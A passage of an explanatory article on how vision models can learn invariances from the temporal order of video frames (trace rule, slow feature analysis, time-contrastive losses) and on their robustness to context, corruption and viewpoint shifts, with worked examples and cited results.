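# Learning invariances from temporal structure, and the robustness of vision models to distribution shift

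## What do invariance and distribution shift mean for a vision model?

Learning from temporal structure uses the order of frames in a video, instead of human labels, to teach a vision model which visual changes to ignore. It relies on temporal continuity, the fact that images close in time usually show the same objects and scene. An early version, slow feature analysis, extracts properties of a video that change slowly. Later versions train large neural networks on the same principle. The approach matters for safety because vision models often fail on familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions, and a model that had learned to ignore the right changes might fail less often.

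Suppose a camera films someone picking up a mug from a desk, turning it round and carrying it into the kitchen. The correct label is "mug" throughout, though almost every pixel is different by the end. The viewpoint changes as the mug turns, so the handle goes out of sight and the back comes into view. The lighting changes between the desk lamp and the kitchen window, so the same glaze produces different pixel values. Fingers cover part of the mug, which is called occlusion. The context changes from a keyboard and papers to a sink and plates.

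### Representations, and two ways of handling a change

Most current vision models do not work from pixels all the way through. A trained network, the encoder, turns each image into a list of numbers called the representation (or embedding), and the rest of the system works from that list. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, treat the representation as a mathematical function from images to vectors, which lets them say exactly what ignoring a change amounts to. Write x for an image, h(x) for its representation, and t for a transformation that leaves the correct label alone, such as a turn of the mug. The representation is invariant to t if, for every image x,

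h(t(x)) = h(x)

Real encoders satisfy the equation only approximately. The equation is also a poor goal on its own, because an encoder that gave every image the same list would satisfy it perfectly but recognise nothing, an outcome researchers call collapse. A useful representation must stay nearly the same when the mug turns but change when the mug is replaced by a bowl.

Equivariance is the alternative. Here the representation does change with the image, but in a predictable way:

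h(t(x)) = u(h(x))

The operation u depends on the transformation, not on the particular image. Lenc and Vedaldi illustrate this with HOG, an older hand-designed representation that records the directions of edges in each small cell of a picture. When a picture is flipped left to right, its HOG numbers swap places in a fixed pattern, so anyone who knows the pattern can still detect the flip. They also want u to be simple, ideally linear. Without that condition the definition would exclude very little, because for any encoder that loses no information, u could recover the image, transform it, and encode it again.

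Formally, invariance is the special case of equivariance in which u does nothing. *Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation* (2025) points this out and explains that people still contrast the two because an equivariant representation keeps the information about the change, while an invariant one discards it.

Invariance sometimes discards information that a task needs. A robot that has to pick up a mug needs to know where the handle is, even though a program that only names the mug does not. *seq-JEPA* (Ghaemi, Muller and Bakhtiari, 2025) gives the example of colour, which can seem like a nuisance but is needed to tell apart species of flowers or birds that differ mainly in colour. Which invariances are correct therefore depends on what the vision system is for.

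### Training without labels, and measuring the result

In self-supervised training, the encoder learns from targets that a program computes from the images themselves, with no human labels. The most common recipe, as Ghaemi and colleagues describe it, makes two altered copies of an image, such as by cropping, shifting the colours or blurring, and trains the encoder to give both copies similar representations. The choice of alterations therefore determines which invariances the encoder is trained to learn. Two images that the encoder is trained to represent similarly are called a positive pair.

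This works well for changes that a few lines of code can imitate, but not for turning a mug, because a photograph of the front contains no information about what is painted on the back. The notation h(t(x)) is a little misleading for a change of viewpoint, because the change acts on the scene and the new image can't be computed from x alone. A video of the mug turning records both the front and the back.

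Researchers usually test what an encoder has learned with a linear probe. In a typical protocol, described in *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026), the experimenters freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier on its outputs using labelled images, and report accuracy on separate test images, averaged over five runs. The classifier is deliberately weak so that, as *Self-labelling via simultaneous clustering and representation learning* (2019) explains, it depends heavily on the quality of the representation.

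Probe accuracy is only indirect evidence of invariance, though. In *seq-JEPA*, Ghaemi and colleagues tested encoders on synthetic pictures of 3D objects in varying rotations and lighting. They used a linear probe to name the object and a second predictor to recover the rotation between two views, scored by R² (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average). An encoder trained with BYOL, a method that pushes for invariance, reached 82.9% accuracy and a rotation score of 0.12. One trained with ContextSSL, which pushes for equivariance, reached 80.4% accuracy and a rotation score of 0.74. Their accuracies differ by less than three points even though the BYOL encoder discarded most of the rotation information and the ContextSSL encoder kept it. This is possible because a linear classifier can put no weight on the numbers that carry the rotation.

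A failure can also come from the probe rather than the representation. *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (Shi, 2022) observes that the linear layer can rely on accidental cues in its training images, and so retrains only that layer on a small amount of data from the new conditions. If accuracy recovers, the representation already contained the needed information.

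### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training images and the images it receives in use. The standard way to measure the damage is the robustness gap: clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on test images drawn like the training images, minus accuracy under the shift. (The gap can shrink just because clean accuracy is poor, which is why researchers also use effective robustness, the accuracy under a shift beyond what clean accuracy would predict.)

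In a context shift, the object appears against backgrounds or beside things unlike those in training. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) show that a commercial recognition service labelled cows correctly in an Alpine pasture but missed a cow on a beach. For their main experiment, they trained a classifier on pictures from camera traps (motion- or heat-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild) at ten locations in the American Southwest. Its error was 19.06% on other pictures from those locations and 41.04% on pictures from nine new ones, a robustness gap of about 22 points, even though the new locations were in the same region and had a similar overall mix of species.

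When Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to the animal, the errors fell to 8.14% in familiar places and 19.56% in new ones, so the error rate was still more than twice as high in new places. The remaining gap could come from background left in the crop, or from differences in camera type and lighting between places. *ContextShift* (2026) tests object detectors in a more controlled way. It replaces the backgrounds of existing photographs with plain colours, smooth gradients or noise, and separately shrinks, enlarges, rotates or moves objects, for 131,885 altered images in all.

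Image corruption damages the picture and leaves the scene as it was. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a widely used test from 15 types, among them sensor noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. They separate this carefully from adversarial perturbation, in which somebody computes a small change to the pixels specifically to fool the classifier at hand. With f for the whole classifier and y for the right label, the two kinds of robustness are:

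- corruption: the average, over corruptions c, of the probability that f(c(x)) = y
- adversarial: the minimum, over perturbations δ smaller than some budget b, of the probability that f(x + δ) = y

Robustness to corruptions such as fog is an average over changes that happen by accident, while adversarial robustness is performance on the worst change an attacker can find. A model can do well on the average and still fail in the worst case, so its accuracy on foggy images is little evidence of how it will perform against an attacker.

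Viewpoint shift means seeing an object from directions that were rare or absent in training. This shift is likely for models trained on photographs, because people usually photograph things from the front. *Objaverse* (2022), which introduced a large collection of 3D models, notes that few people would photograph a television from the floor behind it.

### A school bus on its side

*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known demonstration of viewpoint shift. The researchers tested Inception-v3, a Google classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, on images rendered from detailed 3D models of 30 objects. Twenty were vehicles and the rest were street items such as traffic lights, all from ImageNet categories. Inception-v3 correctly named 83% of the views rendered from ordinary angles, slightly better than its score on real ImageNet photographs.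 The researchers then placed the objects in random positions and rotations against plain grey, and for the median object it was right in only 3.09% of poses. Facebook AI's *Building AI that can understand variation in the world around us* (2021) reproduces a memorable example, a tipped-over school bus that the network labelled a snowplow.

Some of the failures behind the 3% figure are due to size, because the random poses varied distance as well as rotation, and the correct answers clustered where the object was closer to the camera. Alcorn and colleagues also acknowledge that naming an object from an arbitrary pose is an ill-posed task. Their sensitivity test is harder to dismiss. They started from poses that the network got right and looked for the smallest single change that produced a wrong label, typically finding one at a turn of 8 to 10 degrees.

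They also tried to fix this by adding the difficult poses to the training set of another network, AlexNet. Its error on random poses of the training objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven objects held out of that training it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had learned to recognize those particular objects in strange poses, and very little of that carried over to other objects.

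*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, places the work on the boundary between adversarial robustness and ordinary generalisation. That seems right, because someone can search for a pose that breaks a model, but such poses can also occur without an adversary, as when a bus tips over in an accident.

In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) repeated the exercise with 38 newer networks, testing rotation separately from size. Accuracy fell by 29.5% on average when the object was not upright, and by 14.5% for the best network. Networks trained on very large datasets did much better than the others, while the choice between supervised and self-supervised training mattered little. When an object was both rotated and rescaled, the chance of a correct answer was roughly the product of the chances under each change alone,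 so a network that is right 80% of the time under each would be right about 64% of the time under both.

By 2024, AI models differed widely in how well they recognized objects in unusual poses. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested people and models on choosing between two labels for each image, so guessing would score 50%. On rotated objects, people with unlimited time scored 98.9%, the best pure vision network scored 70.1%, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which handles both text and images, scored 97.7%. The test was somewhat unfair to the vision networks because nearly half of the rotated images were chosen because another network had failed on them. On the remaining rotated images, the best vision network reached 82%. Gemini's result means that the overturned bus can no longer be cited as something AI models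 in general cannot handle.

Changes in viewpoint still cause errors in tasks that require more than choosing between two names. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) finds that performance typically declines as the view moves away from the reference views, even for strong encoders such as DINOv3. In *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026), the robot-control model GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 28.4% of attempts at simulated tasks when the camera was in a new position, and in 38.4% with the paper's remedy added. *Which Way Is Up?* (2026) reports that a few rotated photos in a set lower the accuracy of five current models that reconstruct 3D scenes, and that the models' confidence does not reliably signal the problem. The unreliable confidence may matter more for safety than the loss of accuracy.

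### Three claims in a chain

The argument for learning from video as a route to robustness needs three things to be true.

1. Video contains the relevant changes.
2. Training on video makes the representation invariant to them.
3. That invariance carries over to unfamiliar conditions.

The case for the opening claim is intuitive. *Learning Visual Features Under Motion Invariance* (2019) contrasts ImageNet, a collection of unrelated pictures, with video, in which one view passes smoothly into the next. But videos, like photographs, mostly show objects in common poses. People film buses driving along roads far more often than buses lying on their sides. Abbas and Deny also tested their networks on frames from videos that workers had shot while walking around household and street objects. Accuracy was only 5.2% lower than on ordinary photographs of the same categories. They suggest the drop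 was small because someone walking around an object does not necessarily reach the most unusual views.

The hope of learning invariance from video is an old one. *Slow and steady feature analysis* (2015) describes unlabelled video as an appealing resource for recovering invariance to pose and illumination. But if a video shows a mug turning on a desk, the desk is in every frame, so an encoder could make neighbouring frames agree by representing the desk and neglecting the mug. That would satisfy the training objective but leave the model more vulnerable to a context shift than before.

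A safety argument depends on whether invariance transfers to unfamiliar conditions, and the early evidence is mixed. Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization In Robust Invariant Representation*, tested whether invariance learned in one domain carries over to domains the model has never seen, and report that it did in their experiments. The AlexNet that Alcorn and colleagues retrained is a counterexample, at least for strange poses and a training set of 30 objects. Neither experiment compared training on video with training on still images. *Self-supervised video pretraining yields robust and more human-aligned visual representations* (2022) does make that comparison and, as its title indicates, finds in favor of video.

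## How can a system learn invariance from things that change slowly?

When the front and back of a turning mug appear within half a second of each other, a learning system can take the timing as evidence that both views show the same thing. In *Learning Invariance from Transformation Sequences*, Földiák (1991) built this idea into a learning rule for simulated neurons. Slow feature analysis later turned it into an optimization problem that a computer can solve exactly.

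### The trace rule

A simulated neuron, or unit, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. In Hebbian learning, a classic way to train such units, a weight grows whenever its input and the unit's output are active together. A unit that already responds to the front of the mug will come to respond to it more strongly. But Hebbian learning can't make the same unit respond to the back of the mug, because the unit is inactive when the back comes into view, so its weights don't change.

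Földiák's rule multiplies each input by a trace of the unit's recent activity, instead of by its activity at that moment. Write x_j(t) for input j at time t, y(t) for the unit's output and ȳ(t) for the trace. In its basic form the rule is

ȳ(t) = β ȳ(t − 1) + (1 − β) y(t)

change in weight j = α ȳ(t) x_j(t)

where β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the memory fades, and α sets the speed of learning. Take β = 0.5, and suppose that the unit's output is 1 for the front of the mug and, to begin with, 0 for the back.

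1. The front appears. The trace rises from 0 to 0.5, and the weights from the inputs active in the front view grow.
2. The mug turns, and the back activates other inputs. The unit's output is 0, but the trace has only fallen to 0.25, so the weights from those inputs grow too, at half the earlier rate.
3. After enough turns, the back alone makes the unit respond. That response keeps the trace up when the next view arrives, so the unit can pick up that view as well.

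On its own, the rule would let the weights grow without limit, and every unit might learn the same mug. In *Learning invariant responses to the natural transformations of objects*, Wallis, Rolls and Földiák (1993) therefore rescale each unit's weights to a fixed length and make nearby units inhibit one another, which encourages different units to respond to different objects. They suggest a trace that fades over about half a second. They argue that one view of an object often follows another within that time, while two different objects are unlikely to follow each other consistently enough for a unit to link them.

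Földiák had demonstrated the rule on shifts in position. Wallis and colleagues tested the same invariance in a four-layer network by sweeping three simple shapes, such as a T, across its input 1,000 times in random order. They measured how much each unit's response varied with shape relative to how much it varied with position. This ratio was much higher for the best units in networks trained with the trace than for those in networks trained without it or not trained at all. Rolls and Milward (2000) later found that a newer version of the network learned better when the trace left out the current response. This fits the rule's logic, because only the memory of earlier views can link one view to another.

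The rule doesn't refer to objects, though, so a unit will link any images that follow one another. *Deformation-specific and deformation-invariant visual object recognition* (Webb and Rolls, 2014) shows this with 108 computer-generated images of three people, each standing, sitting and walking, from 12 directions. When all the images of one person came before those of the next, the network learned to identify the person in any pose, with 96% accuracy. When the same images were grouped by pose, it learned to identify the pose regardless of the person, also with 96% accuracy. Plain Hebbian learning reached 52% and 56% on the two tasks, where guessing would give about 33%.

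So the order of the images alone decided which invariance the network learned. But the experimenters had sorted the images by the answer they wanted, which supplied much of the information that labels would have. Ordinary video isn't sorted this way. *Exploiting temporal continuity of views to learn visual object invariance* (Bart and Hegdé, 2013) discusses a model in which researchers deliberately broke the continuity, for example by swapping in a car at one position while a face moved across the view. Individual units learned the false link, but the population of units still represented the objects reliably until about 25% of the exposure was altered, because the swaps fell at random positions and most units were right about any given position. A larger population wouldn't average away a consistent false link, such as the one between the mug and the desk under it, because this protection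 depends on the errors being random.

### Slow feature analysis

Whereas the trace rule is a procedure for changing weights, *Slow feature analysis* (Wiskott and Sejnowski, 2002) starts with a description of the desired outputs and computes the functions whose outputs come closest to it.

Sprekeler, Zito and Wiskott (2014), in *An Extension of Slow Feature Analysis for Nonlinear Blind Source Separation*, state the problem as follows. The input x(t) is a list of numbers that changes over time, such as the pixel values of a video. The method looks for functions g_1, g_2 and so on whose outputs y_j(t) = g_j(x(t)) vary as slowly as possible, where angle brackets mean an average over time and slowness is the mean squared time derivative:

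Δ(y_j) = ⟨(dy_j/dt)²⟩

A small Δ means a slow output. The outputs must also meet three constraints:

- ⟨y_j⟩ = 0 (zero mean)
- ⟨y_j²⟩ = 1 (unit variance)
- ⟨y_i y_j⟩ = 0 for every earlier output i (no correlation)

Without constraints, the best solution would be collapse to a constant output, which has Δ = 0, the lowest possible value. The variance constraint rules this out. It also prevents near-collapse, in which the optimization lowers Δ by shrinking every signal towards zero, since dividing an output by 10 divides its Δ by 100. The zero-mean constraint is needed because a constant output of 1 also satisfies ⟨y²⟩ = 1.

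The outputs must be uncorrelated, so the second cannot be a copy of the first. This constraint also orders the outputs by slowness. The first is the slowest signal the method can produce, the second is the slowest that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

Each function g_j is also restricted to the input at a single instant. Averaging the last hundred frames would give a slow output from almost any video, but *Slow Feature Analysis (SFA)*, a web page from Wiskott's institute, the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, describes that kind of smoothing as easy and useless. Slow feature analysis has to find something in the current frame that changes slowly over time.

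### A worked example

Suppose that the input consists of two signals:

x1(t) = sin t + cos²(11t)

x2(t) = cos(11t)

Plotted as a point, the pair moves quickly back and forth along a parabola while the whole parabola drifts slowly up and down, as the Institut für Neuroinformatik's page illustrates. The goal is to find the slow drift, sin t.

Dividing a signal's mean squared derivative by its variance allows signals of different sizes to be compared. This ratio is 61 / 0.625 = 97.6 for x1 and 60.5 / 0.5 = 121 for x2, so both are fast, and no weighted sum of the two has a ratio below 97.6. But x1 − x2² equals sin t, which has a ratio of 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.

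Slow feature analysis finds that combination without anyone specifying it. It first expands the inputs nonlinearly, computing x1, x2, x1², x1x2 and x2² and subtracting the mean of each. Any quadratic function of the inputs is then a weighted sum of these five signals, up to a constant. The new signal x2² is even faster than the originals, with a score of 484, because squaring the wave doubles its frequency. It's useful only because it cancels the fast part of x1.

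Next, the program whitens the five signals by rotating and rescaling them until each has variance 1 and no two are correlated. After that, any set of perpendicular directions meets all the constraints, so only slowness is left to optimize.

Finally, the program takes the time derivative of the whitened signals and looks for the directions in which that derivative varies least. These are the eigenvectors of the derivative's covariance matrix with the smallest eigenvalues, and each eigenvalue is the Δ of the corresponding output. Sprekeler and colleagues write whitening and this last step together as one equation, a generalized eigenvalue problem:

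Ċ W = C W Λ

Here C is the covariance matrix of the expanded signals, Ċ is the matrix of average products of their derivatives, W holds the weights, and Λ holds the eigenvalues.

Two of the five signals are enough to check the answer by hand. For the combination w1·x1 + w2·x2², the two quantities are

mean squared derivative = 61w1² + 121w1w2 + 60.5w2²

variance = 0.625w1² + 0.25w1w2 + 0.125w2²

Setting w1 = 1 and w2 = −1 gives 0.5 for both, so the score is 1. With all five signals, the rounded eigenvalues are 1, 121, 229, 358 and 484. The first output is sin t, multiplied by √2 to give it unit variance, and the second is x2. The gap between 1 and 121 clearly shows that the input contains one slow quantity.

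Because this is an eigenvalue problem, the method is guaranteed to find the best functions in the family it searches, as Wiskott and Sejnowski stress. But the number of terms in those functions grows quickly with the number of inputs. Two inputs have five quadratic terms, while a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has about 50 million. For large inputs, they apply the method in a hierarchy, where later modules work on the outputs of earlier ones.

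They trained such a network on one-dimensional objects, much simpler than photographs. It learned to ignore position, size, rotation, contrast or, less well, illumination, and which one it ignored depended only on what changed in the training sequences. Unlike the AlexNet that Alcorn and colleagues retrained on strange poses, it generalized well to new objects after training on only a few. It performed worse when it had to learn several invariances at once, which is a concern for video, where position, size and lighting often change together.

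### Penalties instead of constraints

Modern neural networks often replace the hard constraints with penalties. VICReg, a self-supervised method from 2022, penalizes differences between the representations of a positive pair, outputs whose variance falls below a threshold, and correlation between outputs. Wiest (2026), in *Temporal Regularized Learning*, points out that VICReg is a soft form of slow feature analysis when the positive pair consists of neighbours in time.

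Wiest tested a version of it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, arranged as a stream with 16 images of the same digit in a row. A linear probe on the trained network reached 96.48% accuracy. Without the variance penalty, the network collapsed, with the median variance of its outputs falling to about 0.000014 and accuracy to 15.36%, not much better than guessing among ten digits. Without the correlation penalty, training diverged in all five runs.

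These results are much stronger evidence for the need to protect against collapse than for learning from time. Shuffling the stream lowered accuracy by only 1.08 points, and an untrained network with random weights already reached 95.09%, compared with 90.07% for classical slow feature analysis. A less restricted version of Wiest's method matched supervised training, at 98.41% against 98.44%, but the stream was sorted using the digit labels, so the method was hardly learning without labels.

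Wiest also works out how the slowness penalty differs from the trace rule, which has the same aim. The penalty changes a weight in proportion to the previous output minus the current one, while the trace rule uses the sum of the two.

### When do slow outputs match real causes?

A slow output would be most useful if it matched a real cause of the image, such as the angle of the mug or the brightness of the lamp. Sprekeler and colleagues prove that this happens under strict conditions. They call the hidden causes sources, s(t), and assume that the sources produce the input through some unknown function F:

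x(t) = F(s(t))

The theorem assumes that the sources are statistically independent, that they vary smoothly, and that their statistics stay the same over time. F must depend only on the sources' present state and must never produce the same input from two different states. The method must also be able to use practically any function of the input.

The proof first shows that the slowest outputs are the same whether the method receives the pixels or the sources, however complicated F is. Any function g of the pixels is also a function of the sources, namely F followed by g. So if the method can use any function, it can produce exactly the same outputs from the pixels as from the sources.

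With the sources as its input, slow feature analysis would split into a separate eigenvalue problem for each source, because the sources are independent. The solutions for each source are functions that Sprekeler and colleagues call its harmonics. The first (after the constant) rises steadily with the source, and later ones go up and down more often and so change faster. Every output of the full problem is a product of harmonics, and its Δ is the sum of theirs. The slowest output is therefore the first harmonic of the slowest source. Because that harmonic always rises with the source, it is the source itself on a stretched scale, or without any stretching if the source has Gaussian statistics.

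The later outputs are harder to interpret. For Gaussian sources, the second harmonic has twice the Δ of the first. If the lamp's brightness has a Δ of 1 and the mug's angle has a Δ of 2.5, the first output is the brightness and the second is a distorted version of it, with a Δ of 2. The angle comes third at best. To deal with this, the paper's extended algorithm, xSFA, estimates the slowest source, removes every nonlinear version of it from the data, and runs the analysis again.

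When pairs of excerpts from Bartók's string quartets were mixed with a spiral-shaped function, xSFA recovered both excerpts, with a correlation above 0.9, for more than 90% of the pairs. kTDSEP, an older method that also relies on timing, did so for 20%. With six artificial sources and 100,000 samples, xSFA recovered only four to the same standard, because errors in the early estimates carry over to the later ones.

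Sources with similar speeds also need a lot of data. If two sources have Δ values that differ by δ, the recording has to last roughly

T ≈ τ (Δ/δ)²

where τ is the time over which a source stays correlated with itself. A difference of 5% takes 400 stretches of length τ. If things in a scene typically took ten seconds to change, separating two such causes would take over an hour of video.

Natural video probably breaks several of the assumptions. Causes are often dependent, since mugs tend to be in kitchens and a moving camera shifts everything in view. Different scenes can produce the same image, as when two mugs differ only on the side facing away. Edited films contain cuts. The identity of the object in view stays fixed and then jumps, rather than varying smoothly. Real networks can also compute only some functions of the input. Sprekeler and colleagues report that xSFA could not separate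 two mixed pictures that a method that doesn't use time had separated. They suspect that coarse patterns of light and dark made the pictures correlated.

The theorem therefore explains how slowness can reveal causes, but it gives no guarantee for a network trained on internet video. Other work applies different temporal methods to the same mathematical problem, such as *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (2016). ICA stands for independent component analysis, which recovers independent sources from their mixtures.

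### An early test on cluttered video

Liao, Leibo and Poggio (2018) tried the idea on real footage in *Unsupervised learning of clutter-resistant visual representations from natural videos* (the work is from 2014, but the memo is dated 2018). They write that earlier successes had used rather contrived cases, with synthetic objects on uniform backgrounds.

They first showed why backgrounds are a problem. Their system had to decide whether two rendered pictures showed the same face, after grouping many views of each training face. On plain backgrounds it got more than 70% right, while comparing raw pixels did no better than chance. Accuracy dropped significantly when they gave each training face a background that stayed the same across all its views and gave every test picture a different background.

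To solve this, they filtered out most of the background before temporal learning. They used large templates cut from photographs of faces, which match little besides faces, whereas a template of a few pixels matches many things in a cluttered scene. The system compares each frame with 5,500 of these face patches, at every position and at many sizes, and keeps the best match for each patch. The resulting 5,500 numbers describe the face and are mostly unaffected by the background.

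To learn from time, the system simply stores these lists for the frames of 375 YouTube videos and groups frames from the same stretch of video, without gradually adjusting any weights. For a new picture, it measures the similarity to every stored frame and combines the similarities within each group, for instance by averaging. If one group contains a person turning from left to right, a new face should get a similar score from that group whichever way it is turned.

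Liao and colleagues tested the system on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of ordinary photographs, without first cropping or aligning the faces. Guessing would score 50%. The simplest version scored 75.57% and a combination of three versions scored 81.32%, compared with 57.73% for a standard baseline. When the photographs were randomly shifted, resized and rotated, the combined version still scored 81.10%. The designers had built tolerance to those changes into the face-patch layer, so this result isn't evidence for learning from time.

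Better evidence comes from varying the temporal window. With videos cut to 60 seconds, accuracy rose as the groups grew from single frames to 2, 10 and 60 seconds. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a similar system on 224 videos of cats and dogs, then tested it on telling lions from tigers, using 16 labelled examples. Grouping frames over 10 seconds helped. When the researchers scrambled the frames before grouping them, performance fell to the level it had without grouping, so the gain came from the order of the frames, not just from combining many of them.

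The system still had a lot of help. People had chosen videos of faces for a face task, and the patches came from a separate set of face photographs, so the system didn't have to discover from the videos that faces mattered. Liao and colleagues warn that few other researchers used the unaligned photographs, and that their model was probably further behind the best systems of the time than the comparison suggests.

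## How do current methods learn from neighbouring video frames?

Liao and colleagues' system stored video frames and grouped those from the same stretch of video. Current methods instead train the weights of a large neural network so that frames close in time get similar representations. Most adapt a self-supervised method for still images, in which two altered copies of one photograph form the positive pair. They replace one copy with another frame from the same video.

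### The InfoNCE loss

An encoder that learned only to make neighbouring frames agree could collapse. Time-contrastive learning prevents this by also pushing each frame away from negatives, which are frames from other moments or other videos. The usual loss for this is InfoNCE, which Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning*, apply to head-camera video. For one frame it is

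loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ) ) ]

Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the representations of the frame and its temporal neighbour, and each s⁻ is the cosine similarity between the representations of the frame and one negative. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The temperature τ is a constant that the experimenters choose.

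The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the true neighbour among all the candidates, and the loss is small when this probability is close to 1.

Suppose a frame of the mug has three negatives, each at similarity 0.2, and the temperature is 0.2. Each negative adds exp(0.2/0.2) = 2.72 to the denominator, and the three together add 8.15.

- After a small turn, the neighbour might have a similarity of 0.8. It contributes exp(4) = 54.6, so the fraction is 54.6 / 62.8 = 0.87 and the loss is about 0.14.
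- After a large turn, the similarity might be only 0.3. The neighbour contributes exp(1.5) = 4.48, so the fraction is 4.48 / 12.6 = 0.35 and the loss is about 1.04.

The same small increase in similarity also lowers the loss about five times as much after the large turn as after the small one. Training therefore adjusts the encoder most for the pairs it matches badly. This is useful if the mug has turned, but the loss would be just as high if the frames matched as badly because the person had looked from the mug to a plate.

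Collapse no longer minimises the loss. If every image had the same representation, all four similarities would be 1, the fraction would be 1/4, and the loss would be 1.39, higher than in either case above.

### Three ways to train on pairs of frames

SimCLR-TT, where TT stands for "through time", applies this loss with a single encoder. In *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning*, Yu, Aubret and colleagues (2024) trained it on head-camera video of 38 toddlers and their caregivers playing with the same 24 toys. By default, the positive is the next frame, 1/30 of a second later, and the negatives are the other images in a random batch of 256. They set the temperature to 0.08. The two losses in the mug example would then be 0.002 and 0.62, so a pair that already matches well has almost no influence on training.

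With only 24 toys, some of the negatives must show the same toy as the frame they are compared with. If every image showed one toy and all toys were equally common, each frame would have about ten such negatives in its batch. The loss pushes these away from the frame too, although an invariant representation should match them to it.

The time-based version of MoCo v3, which Schaumlöffel and colleagues used, has two encoders. Training adjusts the weights of the query encoder, θ_q, in the normal way. The weights of the momentum encoder, θ_k, follow slowly behind:

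θ_k ← m θ_k + (1 − m) θ_q

The program picks the neighbour at random from the temporal window. The query encoder processes the frame, and the momentum encoder processes the neighbour and the negatives. If m were 0.99, the momentum encoder would move 1% of the way towards the query encoder at each step, so the targets would change gradually during training. The training data was Ego4D, about 3,600 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by 931 people.

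BYOL-TT uses no negatives. It also has a trained network and a slowly following copy, but adds a small predictor, q, that tries to compute the copy's output for the neighbouring frame from the trained network's output for the current one:

loss = 2 − 2 · similarity( q(z_t), z′_t+ΔT )

For vectors of length 1, this equals the squared distance between them, so it closely resembles the Δ of slow feature analysis. But BYOL-TT has no variance constraint, so a collapsed network would reach the lowest possible loss, 0. In practice, the asymmetry between the two sides prevents collapse. Only one side has a predictor, and training adjusts only that side. Kuhn, Maes and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeVJEPA* that such asymmetries work well but come with no mathematical guarantee against collapse.

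Neighbouring frames can also serve as negatives. In *Time-Contrastive Networks* (2017), the positive pair is two views of the same moment from different cameras, and the negative is a similar-looking frame from slightly earlier or later. The loss trains the encoder to place the two views closer to each other than to the negative, by a set margin. The resulting representation should stay the same when the viewpoint changes but differ when a hand moves, which a robot needs in order to copy a person's actions. A slowness objective would train the encoder to discard that movement.

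### The temporal window

With a wider temporal window, the frames in a positive pair can differ more, such as by a half turn of a mug instead of a few degrees. More pairs will also show two different objects. If a child looks at each toy for three seconds, about 1% of pairs taken 1/30 of a second apart will show different toys, compared with half of pairs taken 1.5 seconds apart.

The best time window depends on how the person behind the camera behaves. Yu and colleagues tried windows from 1/30 of a second to 3 seconds and tested how well a linear probe could identify the toys. Accuracy was highest at 1.5 seconds with the toddlers' video, but only fell as the window widened with the adults' video. This is probably because the toddlers looked for longer at toys they were holding.

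Schaumlöffel and colleagues settled on 3 seconds for one type of network (ResNet-50) and 1 second for another (ViT), so the choice also depends on the network. They also used a model to estimate where each camera wearer was looking, and tried restricting positive pairs to frames from a single fixation, a period in which the gaze stays roughly still. This improved object recognition, presumably because it removed pairs of different objects.

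Learning similar representations for different objects can be useful. Someone cooking looks from the knife to the onion to the pan, and an encoder that pulls those views together learns that the objects belong in the same kind of place. The same researchers found that temporal training made the similarities between objects better match how often the objects occur together in photographs. These associations reflect the real world, but they could hurt performance under a context shift, such as when a knife appears in a flower bed.

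The amount an object changes between paired frames matters, as well as the time between them. In *Time to augment self-supervised visual representation learning*, Aubret, Ernst and colleagues (2022) trained SimCLR-TT on computer-generated grey toys that rotated at different speeds. Faster rotation made the encoder better at identifying a toy's category but worse at telling individual toys apart. An encoder trained to match two random views of a toy tends to keep the general shape and lose the details that distinguish it from others in its category.

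### The crop

A toy may fill only a small part of a head-camera frame, so Yu and colleagues cut out a square around the point where the child was looking. Accuracy was 78.4% with squares of 480 by 480 pixels at a fixed position, 83.8% with 128-pixel squares at a fixed position, and 86.3% when the 128-pixel squares followed the child's gaze. Most of the gain therefore came from using a smaller crop. Squares of 64 pixels did worse (83.1% with gaze), probably because they cut off parts of the toys. However, the test images were also cropped around the toys, which may have favoured encoders trained on similar crops.

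On Ego4D, where the frames are 540 pixels wide, Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that crops of 224 or 336 pixels were best for recognizing objects and made the encoder rely less on the background. Scene recognition, however, kept improving as the crop grew. They also compared their full method, which uses both gaze crops and temporal pairs, with ordinary training on whole frames. For the ViT, accuracy on COIL-100, a test of recognizing individual objects from different angles, rose from 79.24% to 86.94%, while accuracy on Places365, a test of naming scenes, fell from 44.49% to 39.84%. Accuracy on ImageNet barely changed (49.47% against 49.86%).

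Cropping may help by making objects bigger as well as by removing the background. Yu, Aubret and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Cortical Magnification Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning*, enlarged the centre of each picture and compressed the edges, roughly as the human visual system does. This raised the accuracy of SimCLR-TT from 60.8% to 63.4% on CORe50, a set of videos of people handling objects. It also raised accuracy by about one point on toys against plain black, where there was no background to remove, so they suggest that part of the benefit comes from the larger objects. However, that gain was smaller than the variation between training runs.

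### Added image alterations

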